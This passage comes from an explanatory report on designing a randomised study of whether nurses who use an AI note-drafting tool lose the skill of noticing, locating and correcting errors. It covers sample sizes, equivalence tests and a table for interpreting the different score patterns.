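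Random assignment is the part most often missing, and both colonoscopy studies lacked it. For hospitals that won't withhold the tool from anyone for long, Gan and Gan suggest introducing it to teams in random order until every team has it. The analysis then has to allow for calendar time, because the share of teams with the tool rises from month to month. Assigning whole teams also keeps nurses in one group from picking up the other group's habits, but it requires more nurses because colleagues tend to score alike.

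The researchers should use software logs to record how many notes each nurse wrote herself and how many drafts she signed. In the logic puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, some participants' reports of their AI use disagreed with the logs. Gan and Gan describe a similar gap in aviation records. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

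### Sample size and interpretation

The number of nurses the study needs depends on the smallest loss worth detecting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the harm in Liu and colleagues' experiments at about 0.42 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size on each of three outcomes, with an overall false-positive risk of 5 percent, the study needs about 120 nurses per group. If a fifth of them drop out, it has to recruit 150 per group, which is why the total is 300. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take more than 500 per group. These figures are only a starting point, because results from sessions of a few minutes are a poor guide to what happens over 26 weeks. The statistical test should also be able to detect an improvement, since access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard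 deviations in a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, described in the same paper.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for measuring how well people judge claims on their own after practising with AI, and several of its rules apply here. The main analysis should include all participants, each in the group they were randomly assigned to, with a stated method for handling missing final tests. Adding nurses can't fully make up for having too few different errors, because a result from 20 doses may not hold for other doses.

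Trattner also warns that a group can score below a comparison group that kept practising without having got worse. Suppose the nurses without AI improve from 70 to 76 percent on the correction block and the AI group stays at 70. The AI group may have missed out on learning without losing skill. But if the second test was easier because the nurses knew the format, the AI group could have lost skill even though its score didn't change. A practice test before the baseline would remove most of this familiarity effect from the change in scores.

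A non-significant result is not enough to show that noticing held steady. Trattner recommends naming in advance the largest change that would be too small to matter, then checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls within that limit. Suppose researchers set the limit at 0.2 in d′ and test 120 nurses per group on 40 notes each. Chance alone would make the interval extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so they could claim that noticing held steady only if the measured change was smaller than about 0.06.

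Researchers cannot compare two steps by checking which loss was significant. Suppose correction fell by 0.30 standard deviations and noticing by 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.13. The correction loss is significant at the 5 percent level and the noticing loss just misses. But the difference between them is only 0.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.18. Researchers need to test that difference directly, on a scale they chose beforehand, and report whether the result changes on another scale.

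### Reading the patterns

The next table assumes that the AI group's performance fell from its own baseline relative to the comparison group's, and that the scores described as steady passed the test for a negligible change.

| Result in the AI group | Explanations it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| d′ down, localization and correction steady | Nurses still pick out the doubtful sentence and know the right answer, but judge less reliably whether it is an error | Whether they judge the evidence less well or apply a criterion that varies from note to note |
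| Criterion c higher, d′ steady | Nurses need more evidence before they object | Whether they trust the drafts more, expect fewer errors or want to avoid the work of objecting |
| Localization down, d′ and correction steady | Nurses sense that a note is wrong but have become worse at tracing the error | Whether they have lost a method of searching or just put less effort into choosing a sentence |
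| d′ and localization down, correction steady | Nurses search less, or recognise fewer errors, though they still know the answers | Whether they have lost an ability or stopped using it |
| Correction down, d′ and localization steady | Nurses have forgotten right answers but still recognise wrong ones | Whether they gave up sooner, and whether the errors in the noticing block looked odd in themselves |
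| All three down | Nurses have lost knowledge that every step depends on | Whether several skills declined separately, or the nurses were tired, bored or annoyed at losing the tool |

If nurses have forgotten the answers, as one argument about skill loss holds, only their correction scores should fall. If they have lost the habit of checking, as the other holds, their noticing and localization scores should fall. A test can make nurses alert again, so finding no drop in noticing and localization is weaker evidence against a lost habit than finding a drop is for it.

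For the last row, the researchers can add a control task that the AI tool never took over, such as calculating an infusion rate from a paper chart. If the AI group also does worse on this task, tiredness or low effort is a more likely explanation than lack of practice. If the group does as well as before, the nurses have probably lost skill at something the tool was doing for them, provided the control task was hard enough for a loss to show.
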